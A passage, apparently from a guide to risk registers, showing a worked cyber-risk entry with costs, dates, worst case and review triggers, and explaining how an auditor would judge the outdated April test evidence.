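| Action | $200,000 project to install urgent fixes within hours; started in early March, due in early September |
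| Next decision | Choose the next safeguard by early November |
| Worst case | Attackers also destroy the backups and the company can't operate for more than 30 days, which would put it out of business. A copy of the data off the network costs $0.6m a year; installed in May |
| Shared cause | A stronger model would raise nine other rows too |
| Next review | 1 August, or within a week of a relevant release |

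The likelihood range is proportionally as wide as the one the simulation produced for the staged model. The row would score 9 on the heat map and still be amber.

An auditor could check nearly every line of this entry against an email, an invoice or a test report. The auditor should still raise the April test as a finding, because it is the latest evidence on how often attackers get in and it predates the June model. The owner has recorded this weakness and the date by which the testers will address it. If the new test finds that attackers get in twice as often, the estimate will rise to about 23%, above the 16% the directors tolerate, and the faster fixes will still be more than a month away.
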